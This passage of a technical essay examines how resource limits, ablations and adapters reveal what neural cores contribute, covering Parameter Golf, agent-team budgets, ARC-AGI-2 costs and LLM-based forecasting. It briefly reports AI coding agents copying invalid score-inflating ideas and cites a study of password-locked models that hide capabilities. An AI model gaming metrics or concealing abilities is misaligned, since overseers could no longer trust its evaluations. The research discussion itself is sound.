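| 500 MiB | NAVER (Yang and Seo) | 32.06% | 42.23% |
| Smallest above 25% | University College London and Facebook, 29 MB | 26.78% | 32.45% |

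Every leading system used retrieval, and a 6 GiB limit barely reduced accuracy. Facebook's entry kept 18.8 million passages and stored each vector as 256 two-bit numbers, which took 64 bytes instead of DPR's 3,072. Its accuracy was within a point of that of the systems with no size limit. To fit within 500 MiB, teams had to discard most of Wikipedia, and accuracy fell by about 20 points.

The 29 MB system nearly matched the 5.65 GB T5 model, which was almost 200 times larger. The smaller system stored about 40,000 machine-written questions with their answers, alongside human-written ones, but no passages. It answered a new question by finding the most similar stored question and returning its answer. Larger models had prepared the machine-written questions and answers in advance. One wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and another, a full question-answering system, checked that it could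 reproduce the answers. Neither model is included in the 29 MB. Their compute should be counted as training compute, which the contest didn't limit.

Size on disk also excludes anything a system builds after it starts. Facebook's 6 GiB entry built a conventional word-search index while running, so the index used memory but didn't count toward the entry's size. The measure also rewarded skill at packaging, because the smallest systems couldn't use the standard software templates for neural networks.

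Another problem is that NAVER trained its passage classifier on passages that a retriever had chosen for known questions, including the development questions. The choice of which 1.2 million passages to keep therefore carried information about what people were likely to ask, which may be why the reduced system lost less on the development questions than on the test questions.

### Parameter Golf

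OpenAI set a much tighter limit in Parameter Golf, an open contest that ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Each entry could use 16 MB for the model's weights and training code together, and ten minutes of training on eight H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre GPUs. All entrants used the same collection of web text, FineWeb. More than 1,000 people took part and made over 2,000 submissions, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*.

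Contestants had to predict text that the model had not seen in training, and the score was in bits per byte. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, it pays −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/16 costs four. The score is the total cost divided by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ *p*ₜ / number of bytes

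A lower score is better. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 possible bytes scores 8 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes scores comparable across models with different vocabularies, because longer tokens cover more bytes.

OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the best verified score fell to 1.058 by the deadline, an improvement of 13.6%. OpenAI later accepted an entry that scored about 1.057.

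Many of the gains came from shifting the burden to resources that the rules limited less tightly. Storing weights in six bits instead of eight freed about 4 MB, which made room for wider layers and two additional ones. Running some layers repeatedly added depth without adding bytes. The best final model had 11 layers but ran three of them three times each, for 17 processing steps.

Contestants also improved the score without changing the model by using more compute during scoring. The baseline cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had to predict the beginning of each block with almost no context. Contestants instead moved a window along the text 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of context. This improved the score by 0.032 but needed 16 times as many passes through the network.

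### Caches outside the 16 MB

The most dramatic scores came from n-gram caches. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. As the program scores the text, the cache counts which tokens have followed each short run. Before the next prediction it looks up the last few tokens. If it has seen them before, it turns the counts into probabilities, and if not, it tries a shorter run. It then blends the result with the network's prediction:

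*P* = λ *P*(network) + (1 − λ) *P*(cache)

The cache starts empty and fills with text the program has already scored, so it adds nothing to the stored 16 MB. A Q&A page about the contest, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, required any training data used during evaluation to fit within the limit, but the evaluation text itself did not count toward it.

Many entries used hashed caches to save time. A hash function assigns each run of tokens to a slot in a fixed-size table, and different runs sometimes share a slot. The cache in the contestant abaybektursun's proposal in *RFC* covered runs of two to nine tokens with 4 million slots. If each length has its own table, the cache needs 32 million counters, which would take up twice the 16 MB limit even at one byte each.

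In one submission, a single trained network scored 1.1422 with the sliding window and no cache. Adding a cache of runs up to five tokens lowered the score to 0.9884, extending the runs to seven tokens lowered it to 0.8972, and minor adjustments lowered it to 0.8956. The apparent improvement of 0.247 from the cache was larger than the whole contest's verified progress. abaybektursun reported that a cache alone could beat the neural base model.

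In *Return to the Competition*, the contestant Maio says that the organisers banned n-gram caching on 27 March. The ruling put his entry with a cache, which scored 0.9642, at risk of disqualification and left him with a network-only entry that scored 1.1229. The organisers objected to the probabilities from hashed caches, which looked up only the token that actually came next, with no check that the probabilities of all possible tokens added up to 1.

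Suppose a run of six tokens has occurred ten times, and the cache's table is so crowded that every slot already holds about five counts from unrelated text. The cache then gives every possible next token a probability of about 5/10, so the probabilities across a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens add up to about 512. A score in bits per byte is meaningless if the model can assign high probability to every outcome at once.

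abaybektursun found that smaller tables with more collisions could improve the score, which supports this diagnosis. The collisions helped counts pass the minimum that the cache required before using them. Mixing unrelated entries should make a real memory worse, so at least part of the gain was probably a scoring error.

Contestants eventually wrote down four conditions for a valid score, listed in leon2k2k2k's *Parameter Golf*. A prediction may depend only on earlier tokens, the probabilities must add up to 1, a model may learn from a piece of text only after scoring it, and each token gets one score. One n-gram component that met these conditions remained in the best final model, which scored 1.0565.

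Researchers still disagree about how much a correct cache helps. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that, among entries already scoring below 1.10, those with one kind of n-gram model were better by 0.080 on average, the largest difference for any technique. leon2k2k2k argues that byte-level n-gram mixing gives no gain once the probabilities are correct, because it mostly helps with tokens the network already predicts well.

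The second view looks more plausible for large gains. The verified record contains no score below 1. Paudel and Sheshappanavar relied mostly on scores that contestants reported themselves, and excluded only entries below 0.9 as suspected leaks. An invalid entry at 0.96, like Maio's, would pass that filter and make caches look better than they are.

Even a correct cache uses memory that the 16 MB limit doesn't cover. abaybektursun proposed a cap on memory or on time per token during evaluation. For any system that learns or stores things while it runs, the ledger needs an eighth line for working memory.

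### What ten minutes of training leaves out

Maio also improved his score by tuning a small set of added parameters during evaluation while keeping the network's weights fixed. With 48 tuning steps per window of text, the score fell to 0.7406, but the program tuned these parameters on the same tokens it then scored. When Maio restricted the tuning to text already scored, nearly all the benefit disappeared. He describes what remained as an improvement of 0.017, but he reports scores of 1.1775 with the tuning and 1.1602 without it, which means the tuning made the score worse by that amount.

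His experience also shows that training time is a poor measure of compute. He rented nominally identical machines in different countries, and one took 216 milliseconds per training step while another took 91. In ten minutes, the faster machine could train on 2.4 times as much text.

The cost of one training run also excludes the cost of finding the recipe. At the $21.52 an hour Maio paid, a ten-minute run costs about $3.60. Runpod, a cloud company, sponsored the contest with $1 million of compute, enough for more than a quarter of a million such runs. OpenAI reports that nearly all contestants who submitted entries also used AI coding agents, and some agents copied invalid ideas from high-scoring entries and built on them.

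### Comparing systems at equal budgets

In a matched-budget comparison, both systems get the same allowance of some resource, and each is set up to make the best use of it. Suppose a pipeline with a planner, several workers and a critic uses 40,000 tokens on a question and gets 65% right, while the core alone uses 2,000 tokens and gets 50%. The pipeline scores 15 points higher but uses 20 times as many tokens. A fairer comparison would have the core answer each question 20 times and take the majority vote. If that scores 63%, the pipeline's design accounts for two of the 15 points, and the extra tokens account for the other 13.

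*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared reasoning strategies at similar compute budgets and found that elaborate ones often owed their advantage to extra compute. A simple vote over several step-by-step answers frequently beat them when it had a comparable budget. Some strategies, including debates between copies of a model, could even get worse as the budget grew.

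Voting is a strong baseline for questions with short answers, and one 7-million-parameter puzzle solver uses a vote over 1,000 samples. Voting is much less useful for essays or software patches, because two good answers rarely match word for word. Testers then need another way to choose an answer, such as running a program's tests, and must count the compute that takes too.

Two systems that use the same number of tokens can differ in price and running time. Twenty independent attempts can run at once, while a critic can't start until there is an output to review. Suppliers usually charge less for a token the model reads than for one it writes, and agent harnesses may send the same history to the model many times. Testers should say which resource they matched and report the others. It also helps to test several budgets, since the ranking of systems may change between a cent and a dollar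 per question.

The same problem affects claims about teams of agents, in which several copies of a model divide a task and exchange messages. A team usually uses more tokens than one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools and token budgets. They tested 180 configurations across three model families and four benchmarks.

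The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, which agents can split into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. With a fixed token budget, messages between agents take up tokens that a single agent could use on the problem, so a team does better only if it gains more from dividing the work than it loses to coordination.

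Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. That threshold comes from a statistical fit to four benchmarks and 2025 models, and it could easily change with newer ones. Wherever the threshold falls, a report of a team's score should include a single agent's score at the same budget.

### Gains measured in training compute

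Forecasters sometimes want to compare different kinds of improvement, such as a better prompt and a search tool. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If adding a search tool improves a model's performance as much as training it with five times the compute would, the tool's gain is 5.

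"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses published results, not new experiments, to estimate how much extra training compute would match the gain from each of a range of techniques applied after training. Most techniques helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates are for models of the early 2020s, and a technique that helped those models may do little for a current one that learned to work the same way during training.

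Expressing a tool's benefit as an equivalent gain in training compute also makes the result depend on the benchmark. Suppose a tool adds 7 points. If scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the gain is 10^(7/10), or about 5 times. If they rise by only 5 points, the gain is 10^(7/5), or about 25 times. The tool is equally useful in both cases, but its gain is five times as large on the benchmark where training compute helps less. The gain also leaves out the compute the tool adds to each answer, so a technique that uses 50 times as much compute per answer could still show a large gain.

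### The price of a score on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, publishes the cost per task next to each score. In December 2025 it reported that a system from the company Poetiq had solved 54% of the tasks at about $30 each. The system used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its core and had it repeatedly propose, check and revise solutions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, without that kind of system, solved 37.6% at $2.20 a task.

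The Poetiq system therefore scored 16.4 points higher for nearly 14 times the money. But the core and the harness both changed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of refinement. Gemini 3 Pro alone had scored about 31% at $0.81 a task, so with the core held fixed, refinement added about 23 points and multiplied the cost by 37. A matched-budget test would run Gemini 3 Pro about 37 times independently on each task and choose an answer by vote. This would show how much of the 23-point gain came from checking and revising, and how much came from making more attempts.

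Within about a week, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% at $15.72 a task, about half the price of the Poetiq system. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, far above both December systems, at $13.62 a task. Google describes Deep Think as a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Some of the repeated work that Poetiq's program did outside the model can therefore happen inside a supplier's service, where a customer sees one model name and can judge the compute used mainly by the price.

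## What happens when the neural core is removed or scrambled?

Most hybrid systems do nothing without their core, so testers can't measure what the rest would score alone. Forecasting systems built around a language model are an exception. They predict quantities such as electricity demand or flu cases from past values, and the small trained layers on either side of the language model can produce a forecast by themselves. Researchers can therefore remove the core, retrain the remaining layers and compare the two versions. Several groups have run such experiments since 2024 and disagree about whether the language model contributes anything.

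### How a language model forecasts numbers

A language model works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token, so a forecasting system built on one has to put its measurements into the same form. It first rescales the recent history by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then cuts it into patches, short runs of consecutive values that take the place of tokens. *Fusing Large Language Models with Temporal Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple system of this kind as a baseline. The baseline's input history is usually 336 values long, and each patch covers 16 values, with a new patch starting every 8. That makes 42 patches, including a last one padded by repeating the final value.

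An input encoder, here a single trained layer, turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, the size GPT-2 (an OpenAI language model from 2019) uses for its tokens. GPT-2 processes the 42 vectors as if they were words. An output layer multiplies the results by trained weights to get the forecast, for example the next 96 values, and the system restores the original mean and scale.

If the output layer reads all 42 vectors at once, it has 42 × 768 × 96 weights, or about 3.1 million. Each weight applies to one position in the history, so the layer can learn on its own that values at noon tomorrow tend to resemble values at noon today.

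Developers usually freeze most of the language model, which means that training on the time series leaves those weights as they were. They hope that a network that has learned the patterns of text will also pick up patterns in numbers. Much of the dispute concerns three methods from 2023 and 2024:

- OneFitsAll freezes the main layers of GPT-2 and trains only its position embeddings (which mark where each patch stands in the sequence) and its normalisation layers.
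- Time-LLM freezes all of LLaMA, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters. A trained layer in front of it expresses each patch as a mixture of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside the model.
- CALF adds LoRA adapters to GPT-2 and trains this branch to stay close to a second one that works with word embeddings.

### Removing, replacing and scrambling the core

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) started the dispute in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* by disabling the core of all three methods and retraining the remaining layers each time. They used thirteen datasets, including road traffic, weather, flu cases, exchange rates and taxi rides. For each dataset they computed the mean absolute error and the mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, for a total of 26 comparisons per method.

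Tan and colleagues' simplest ablation removes the core and passes the encoded patches straight to the output layer. If the error stays the same, the system didn't need the core for that task. A higher error would be harder to interpret, because the system has also lost any means of combining information from different patches before the output layer. They therefore also tried replacing the core with either a single attention layer, which lets each patch draw on the others, or a single transformer block, which adds a small feed-forward network. Both replacements started from random weights.

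On the weather data, OneFitsAll did almost as well with one attention layer as with GPT-2. Its mean absolute error was 0.254 with GPT-2, 0.256 with the attention layer, and 0.272 with neither. Testing the replacement showed that nearly all of GPT-2's benefit came from combining the patches, which a tiny layer could learn to do from the weather data alone, without pretraining.

The table gives the published counts for the best of the three ablations. Its last column gives the counts for plain removal, calculated from the same published averages.

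| Method | Core | Best of three ablations had lower error | Version with no core had lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | LLaMA | 26 of 26 | 16 of 26, 1 tie |
| CALF | GPT-2 | 22 of 26 | 18 of 26, 1 tie |
| OneFitsAll | GPT-2 | 19 of 26 | 13 of 26, 2 ties |

Tan and colleagues then scrambled the core by randomising its weights, which separates the effect of pretraining on text from the effect of having a large network. They did this only for CALF, on eight datasets, testing random and pretrained cores that were either trained on the time series or left frozen. Out of 16 comparisons, the random core with training had the lowest error in 8, the frozen pretrained core in 5, the pretrained core with training in 3, and the frozen random core in none.

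Pretraining's apparent disadvantage here may reflect a difference in how the two versions were trained. The random network could change all its weights, while the pretrained one could change only its LoRA adapters. Between the frozen versions, which are more directly comparable, the pretrained core had the lower error in 14 of 16 comparisons, but never by more than about 3%. Pretraining on text therefore helped, but only slightly.

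The last test shuffled the input history. If the core captures information about order that the other layers miss, shuffling should raise the intact system's error more than that of the ablated versions. On hourly data from electricity transformers, a complete shuffle raised Time-LLM's error by 51.8% with the core and 56.0% without it. On flu data, it raised error by 99.0% with the core and 76.5% without it. Across the three methods and these two datasets, shuffling raised error more in the intact system than in the version with no core in three of six cases, which gives no sign that the core is especially good at using order.

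A complete shuffle raised every system's error by at least half, but the difference between the systems with a core and those without hardly changed. All of the systems therefore use the order of the values, and the position-specific weights of the output layer are probably enough for that. The result is easily misread as showing that shuffling has little effect. In their introduction, Tan and colleagues report no appreciable change in performance after shuffling, and *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of foundation models as substitutes for specialised ones, concludes that a perturbation that ought to matter "barely registers".

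The core's effect on training time is easier to establish than its effect on accuracy. On the weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, or about 50 hours, while the ablated versions took around two minutes. When accuracy is equal, the ablated versions are clearly the better choice for anyone paying for the hardware.

### What the counts can support

The figures of 26, 22 and 19 compare one intact system with the best of three ablations. If all four versions were equally good, the intact one would come first a quarter of the time, and at least one ablation would beat it in about 19.5 of 26 comparisons. OneFitsAll's 19 is therefore about what chance would produce. Comparing intact OneFitsAll only with the version whose core was removed gives a nearly even split. The counts are good evidence that these cores didn't help on these datasets, but much weaker evidence that they did harm.

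Ablated versions beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, which can't be chance of this kind, but the result depends on how well the intact system ran. Tan and colleagues used the original code and settings, yet their mean squared error for Time-LLM was higher than the published figure on all eight shared datasets. For flu cases, they measured 2.017 against a published 1.435, while their best ablation scored 1.789. If the published figures are right, Time-LLM beats the best ablation in 9 of the 16 comparisons on those datasets and ties in 2. Tan and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate or batch size for some of the ablated versions, which were much smaller, but kept the original settings for the intact systems. An independent rerun is usually stronger evidence than a published best result, but the 26 out of 26 count overstates the strength of the evidence here.

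Pretraining might still help when data are scarce, so some tests were repeated with a tenth of the training data. Time-LLM and its core-free version split 14 comparisons almost evenly. The intact system's figures came from its own paper. For CALF, the versions without GPT-2 did better in 12 of 14 comparisons.

### Training on many datasets at once

Each of those systems learned from a single dataset and then forecast a later stretch of it. Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that a pretrained model has nothing to transfer in this setting. They collected 62 datasets with more than 8 billion observations, trained on 55 of them together, and held out the other 7 for testing. They also tested on unused stretches of 10 of the training datasets. They used GPT-2 with all its layers as the neural core.

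They built two kinds of system. In the pre-aligned one, a trained attention layer matches each patch to a compressed set of GPT-2's word embeddings before it enters the core, which stays frozen. The post-aligned one feeds the encoded patches in directly and trains the core to process them. Both also take a text prompt with the dataset's name and background and some statistics of the recent history. Pre-alignment gave the lower mean squared error on 15 of the 17 test sets.

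Here are the mean squared errors of the pre-aligned system on six of those sets, averaged over four forecast lengths:

| Test set | Pretrained core | Frozen random core | No core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates (familiar) | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| Electricity transformers, ETTm1 (familiar) | 0.353 | 0.382 | 0.328 |
| Road traffic (familiar) | 0.401 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Wind (unseen) | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 |
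| NASDAQ (unseen) | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |
| ZafNoo (unseen) | 0.547 | 0.548 | 0.512 |

By this measure, the pretrained core beat the random one on all 17 datasets, although the gap on ZafNoo was negligible and the random core had the lower mean absolute error there. The intact system beat both ablations on 6 of the 10 familiar datasets and 6 of the 7 unseen ones. The version with no core was best on the other five. The effect of removing the core also varied a great deal. It multiplied the error on NASDAQ by about 2.5 but lowered the error on road traffic by 6%.

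The intact system beat the one with a frozen random core on all 17 sets, but this result is less informative than the comparison with no core. By mean absolute error, the random core did worse than no core on every set. Training the layers around a random network can work well on some tasks, but here the network mostly garbled the patches before they reached the output layer, which could have used them directly. Beating the random core therefore shows only that pretrained weights garble the signal less than random ones do. The evidence that pretrained weights add something is that the intact system beat the version with no core on 12 of the 17 sets.

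A random core is a better control when it can learn. In the post-aligned system, where training could change every weight, a core that started from random weights beat the system with no core on 7 of the 10 familiar datasets and all 7 unseen ones. A large trainable network was therefore useful even without pretraining. The pretrained core beat this stronger control on 7 of the 10 familiar datasets and 5 of the 7 unseen ones, which is a fairer and more modest estimate of what pretraining on text contributed than 17 out of 17.

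Qiu and colleagues attribute the uneven results to what they call shifting, a change over time in the distribution of the values. For example, exchange rates drift to levels they have never reached before, while road traffic repeats every week. The six familiar datasets on which the pre-aligned core helped are the same six that the researchers rate high on shifting. Ten datasets are too few to establish this pattern, but the researchers also generated artificial series with controlled amounts of shift, and the pretrained core's advantage grew as the shift increased.

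They then trained a router, a small component that sends each patch either through the core or around it. With a pretrained core in the pre-aligned system, the router sent 14% to 21% of patches through the core on the four familiar datasets where it didn't help, and 59% to 73% on the other six. On unseen datasets, the share was 65% to 84% with a pretrained core and 14% to 26% with a random one. The router's choices mostly agree with the ablations, but a high share doesn't always mean the core helps. On ZafNoo, 78% of patches went through the core, yet the system without a core forecast better.

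### A head start or a lasting advantage?

Pretraining might let a network learn forecasting sooner, or reach a lower error than it could from random weights. A test that stops early can't distinguish these two effects.

Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, reported that pretrained weights gave a lasting advantage over random ones. They trained Google's T5 language model on a large collection of time series, starting from each kind of weights. The random networks levelled off while the pretrained ones kept improving, so a gap remained at the end of training. The gap appeared at three model sizes, from 60 million to 770 million parameters, and with three ways of turning values into tokens. They inferred that no amount of extra data would let the random networks catch up.

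That is a strong claim to draw from training runs of limited length. The larger random networks also did no better than the smaller ones, which may mean that they trained poorly. If so, a different learning rate or a longer run could narrow the gap. Riachi and colleagues note that the pretrained networks may have done better simply because they had been trained on more data in total, and that extra data of some other kind might have helped as much. Because they ran no version without the core, their results bear on which starting weights a network should have, but not on whether a forecaster needs a network of that kind.

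A better language model isn't always a better starting point for forecasting. Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions, is a better language model than plain T5, but it was a worse starting point throughout. For the first 6 million training tokens, it was worse even than random weights.

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, ran a similar comparison with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, and found that the pretrained network had an early advantage. They measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, which is used for forecasts that state probabilities. After 128 training steps, the pretrained network with LoRA adapters on its attention layers scored 20.10 and its random counterpart scored 154.5. By step 4,096, the two kinds of network had similar errors. With full fine-tuning, the random network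 needed 6.8 times as many steps to reach the same intermediate error.

Roger and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside the network. They fed Wikipedia text to the unmodified language model and trained one linear layer to turn its internal states into curves, without specifying which text should produce which curve. From 1,920 passages, the curves matched 686 different real time series. With random tokens as input, they matched only 4. A network with random weights, given real text, produced fewer distinct matches than the pretrained one, and poorer ones. The variety therefore depends on both the learned weights and meaningful text. Roger and colleagues conclude that text contains repetitions and trends, and that a network trained on it learns sequence patterns that also occur in numerical data.

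This would explain a head start quite well. A network that already represents repetition doesn't have to learn it, but one that starts from nothing can eventually learn it if trained on enough series. Pretraining could then help a user with a small budget a lot, but would add little for one with plenty of data and compute. The evidence comes from a single small model, and the lasting gap in T5 remains unexplained. Either the network or the training collection could be responsible, since the two experiments differed in both.

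### Why the studies disagree

The two studies reached opposing headline conclusions, but many of their results agree. Qiu and colleagues found that their pre-aligned system did better without its core on ETTh1, ETTm1, road traffic and electricity use, four of the datasets on which Tan and colleagues had found the core of Time-LLM dispensable. The results conflict on the other datasets. For exchange rates, removing the core lowered Time-LLM's mean squared error from 0.422 to 0.384 but raised the pre-aligned system's from 0.332 to 0.385. Without their cores, the two systems performed almost equally well.

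Alignment alone is unlikely to explain this. Qiu and colleagues recommend matching patches to word embeddings before the core, but Time-LLM already does that, and it had the worst record of the three methods in the 2024 tests.

They also object that earlier studies used only the shallow layers of language models, and they found that keeping only half the layers of their own core raised the error. The objection fits some systems. OneFitsAll has 85 or 86 million parameters in the 2024 tests, too few for a complete GPT-2, and Su and colleagues kept only two layers. Their shortened GPT-2 did better than a small transformer on the weather and flu data, but worse on all four electrical-transformer temperature sets by mean squared error. Time-LLM, however, has about 6.6 billion parameters in the same tests, nearly all of LLaMA, so missing layers probably didn't cause its failure.

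Tuning could explain small differences, such as the 1% or 2% that separates many ablated systems from intact ones. It is less likely to explain why the NASDAQ error more than doubles without the core.

That leaves the training data as the best candidate. A system that learns from one series and forecasts the same series can get what it needs from the training set. One that learns from 55 datasets and then forecasts an unfamiliar one needs some way to identify what sort of series it has been given, and a large pretrained network may provide it. A direct test would run the same system with and without its core, after training on one dataset and after training on many. The main ablation by Qiu and colleagues covers only training on many datasets, so it can't show whether the core's value rises as the training set broadens.

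In the mixed setting, the core processes the prompt, which contains the dataset's name, background and statistics, so removing the core probably removes that information too. Similarly, removing an agent's tools can remove its command for submitting an answer. Omitting the prompt from the intact system raised its error, especially on unseen datasets. Some of the apparent gain from the language model may therefore come from information about which dataset the numbers came from, and a few extra inputs could give a core-free system much of the same information.

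### A test that could settle it

In their August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues say a decisive comparison would hold fixed the datasets, forecast lengths, data splits, preprocessing, tuning budget and random seeds. The encoder and normalisation should also stay the same, since changing them along with the core tests a different system. Xu, Tang and colleagues ask for intervals on the paired difference between the versions, so that the versions are compared on the same dataset and seed.

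The disputed experiments suggest comparing four versions of the system: one with the pretrained core, one with no core, one with a small trained block instead, and one with a full-sized, trainable core that starts from random weights. Each version should get the same tuning effort. All four should train once on individual datasets and once on the mixture, until every training curve has flattened. The version with no core should receive the prompt's facts as ordinary inputs. It should also exclude the model's word embeddings, because those come from pretraining too.

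Xu and colleagues add that a language-based forecaster has to beat models built for numbers, as well as its own ablations. On their seven unseen datasets, Qiu and colleagues compared their pre-aligned system with three forecasters trained from scratch on time series (Chronos, UniTS and Moirai). Their system beat all three on five datasets, and Moirai was slightly ahead on the other two. But the three forecasters weren't trained on the same data as the pre-aligned system, so the result doesn't isolate the language model's contribution.

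### How far a null result reaches

Tan and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion than some of their readers. They wrote that they were not trying to show that language models have no place in time series work, and they pointed to tasks that combine time series with text. Two years later, after several experiments had produced contrary results, *The Illusion of Replacement* still treated their ablation as a general finding against language components in forecasting.

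When removing a part doesn't change the results, the experiment shows that the part is unnecessary for the tasks tested, with the type of training and connection used. The 2024 benchmarks contain almost no text. A language model can't use what it knows about holidays, elections or factory closures when its input is a column of electrical transformer temperatures.

*Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) interprets the same null result as a hint that language models help most when they add information that isn't in the numerical data. It cites a 2025 experiment in which text improved forecasts most when it included facts that nobody could infer from the series, such as an upcoming event.

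A gain on such tasks would need its own controls. Xu and colleagues describe systems in which arbitrary filler text improves the forecast as much as the real context does, so the text branch helps regardless of what the text says. Replacing the true description with filler of the same length, or with the description of another series, would reveal this. They also propose an experiment that independently varies the presence of the language model and the quality of the number encoding, on tasks where the text carries real information. As of their August survey, nobody had reported running it.

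## How much can a small adapter add by itself?

The trained layers around a forecasting core can hold millions of weights, enough to make a forecast without the core. Some adapters are far smaller. In a February 2026 experiment, training 13 numbers appeared to raise a language model's score on school arithmetic from 76% to 91%. Thirteen numbers can't hold both arithmetic and English, so the core must have supplied most of the skill. That inference is sound for tiny adapters, but people also apply it to adapters large enough to have learned a good deal themselves.

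### Counting LoRA's parameters

For a weight matrix *W* in the core, LoRA's formula is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are the two thin matrices. *B* usually starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the core. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, whose *W* has about 16.8 million weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of LoRA parameters for one matrix as rank × (inputs + outputs). The rank is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the layer's output. At rank 8, the count is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or 1/256 of the original.

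*LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that it could cut the number of trained parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000, which still leaves about 17.5 million. Percentages can make an adapter look smaller than it is. An adapter with 1% as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter core has 80 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 160 MB, ten times the limit for an entire Parameter Golf entry.

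### The capacity argument

An adapter stored in *n* bits has at most 2^*n* possible settings. If everything else stays fixed, each setting produces one behaviour, so training the adapter can select among at most 2^*n* behaviours of the core.

An adapter made of thirteen 16-bit numbers holds 208 bits. If a test has 1,000 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, each answer takes about 10 bits, so the adapter could store about 20 of them. It could instead store a general rule, but 208 bits is only 26 characters of plain text, about the length of the prompt "Let's think step by step." That prompt helps a model that can already reason but would be useless to one that can't, and much the same is true of a 208-bit adapter.

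The argument assumes that developers fixed the core before adapting it to the task, and that *n* includes every choice they made with the task in mind. Trying seven learning rates and keeping the best one adds at most 2.8 bits, which hardly matters. A more serious assumption is that the skill has no short description of its own. Addition modulo 199 fits in one line of code, so a tiny adapter that enabled it would be weak evidence about the core.

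Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the argument precise. They write *C*(*T*) for the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on task *T*, and *C*(*T* | θ) for the length of the shortest one that can also use a core's weights θ. The information the core contains about the task is then

*I* = *C*(*T*) − *C*(*T* | θ)

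Nobody can compute either length exactly. A short program that works gives an upper bound on the second length, but the first is much harder to estimate, so *I* remains unmeasured.

The upper bounds can be very low. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, the pretrained cores scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 72.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the best score from any method was 67.6% with pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones, so the architecture and the adaptation methods could not have produced the skill without pretraining. But the last few points of accuracy can require a much larger program. One smaller core, SmolLM3, kept improving until the program took up about 6.2 GB, roughly the size of the model itself, and the capacity argument can't be used to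 attribute those late gains to the core.

The capacity argument also doesn't show that the core would display the skill unprompted. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to reveal certain capabilities only when given a password. Such a model has the skill in its weights, but a user without the password would see no sign of it. The argument also doesn't establish whether the core contains the skill or memorised test answers.

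### Thirteen parameters

The 13-number adapter comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so they designed a smaller version, TinyLoRA:

*W*′ = *W* + *US*(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

*U*, *S* and *V* come from the singular value decomposition of *W*, a standard factorisation, and describe the directions in which the layer acts most strongly. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest directions. Each *P* is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ. Many layers can share the same *v*, so the whole adapter can shrink to a single trained number.

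Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce a worked solution word by word. In reinforcement learning, it wrote four solutions of its own to each problem and received a reward for each correct final answer. They report these scores:

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
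|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The paper's explanation is that supervised training makes the adapter use capacity on details such as phrasing, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right and so contains at most one bit. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, the rewards total at most 90,000 bits. An adapter of 13 numbers, at 16 bits each, can store at most 208 of them.

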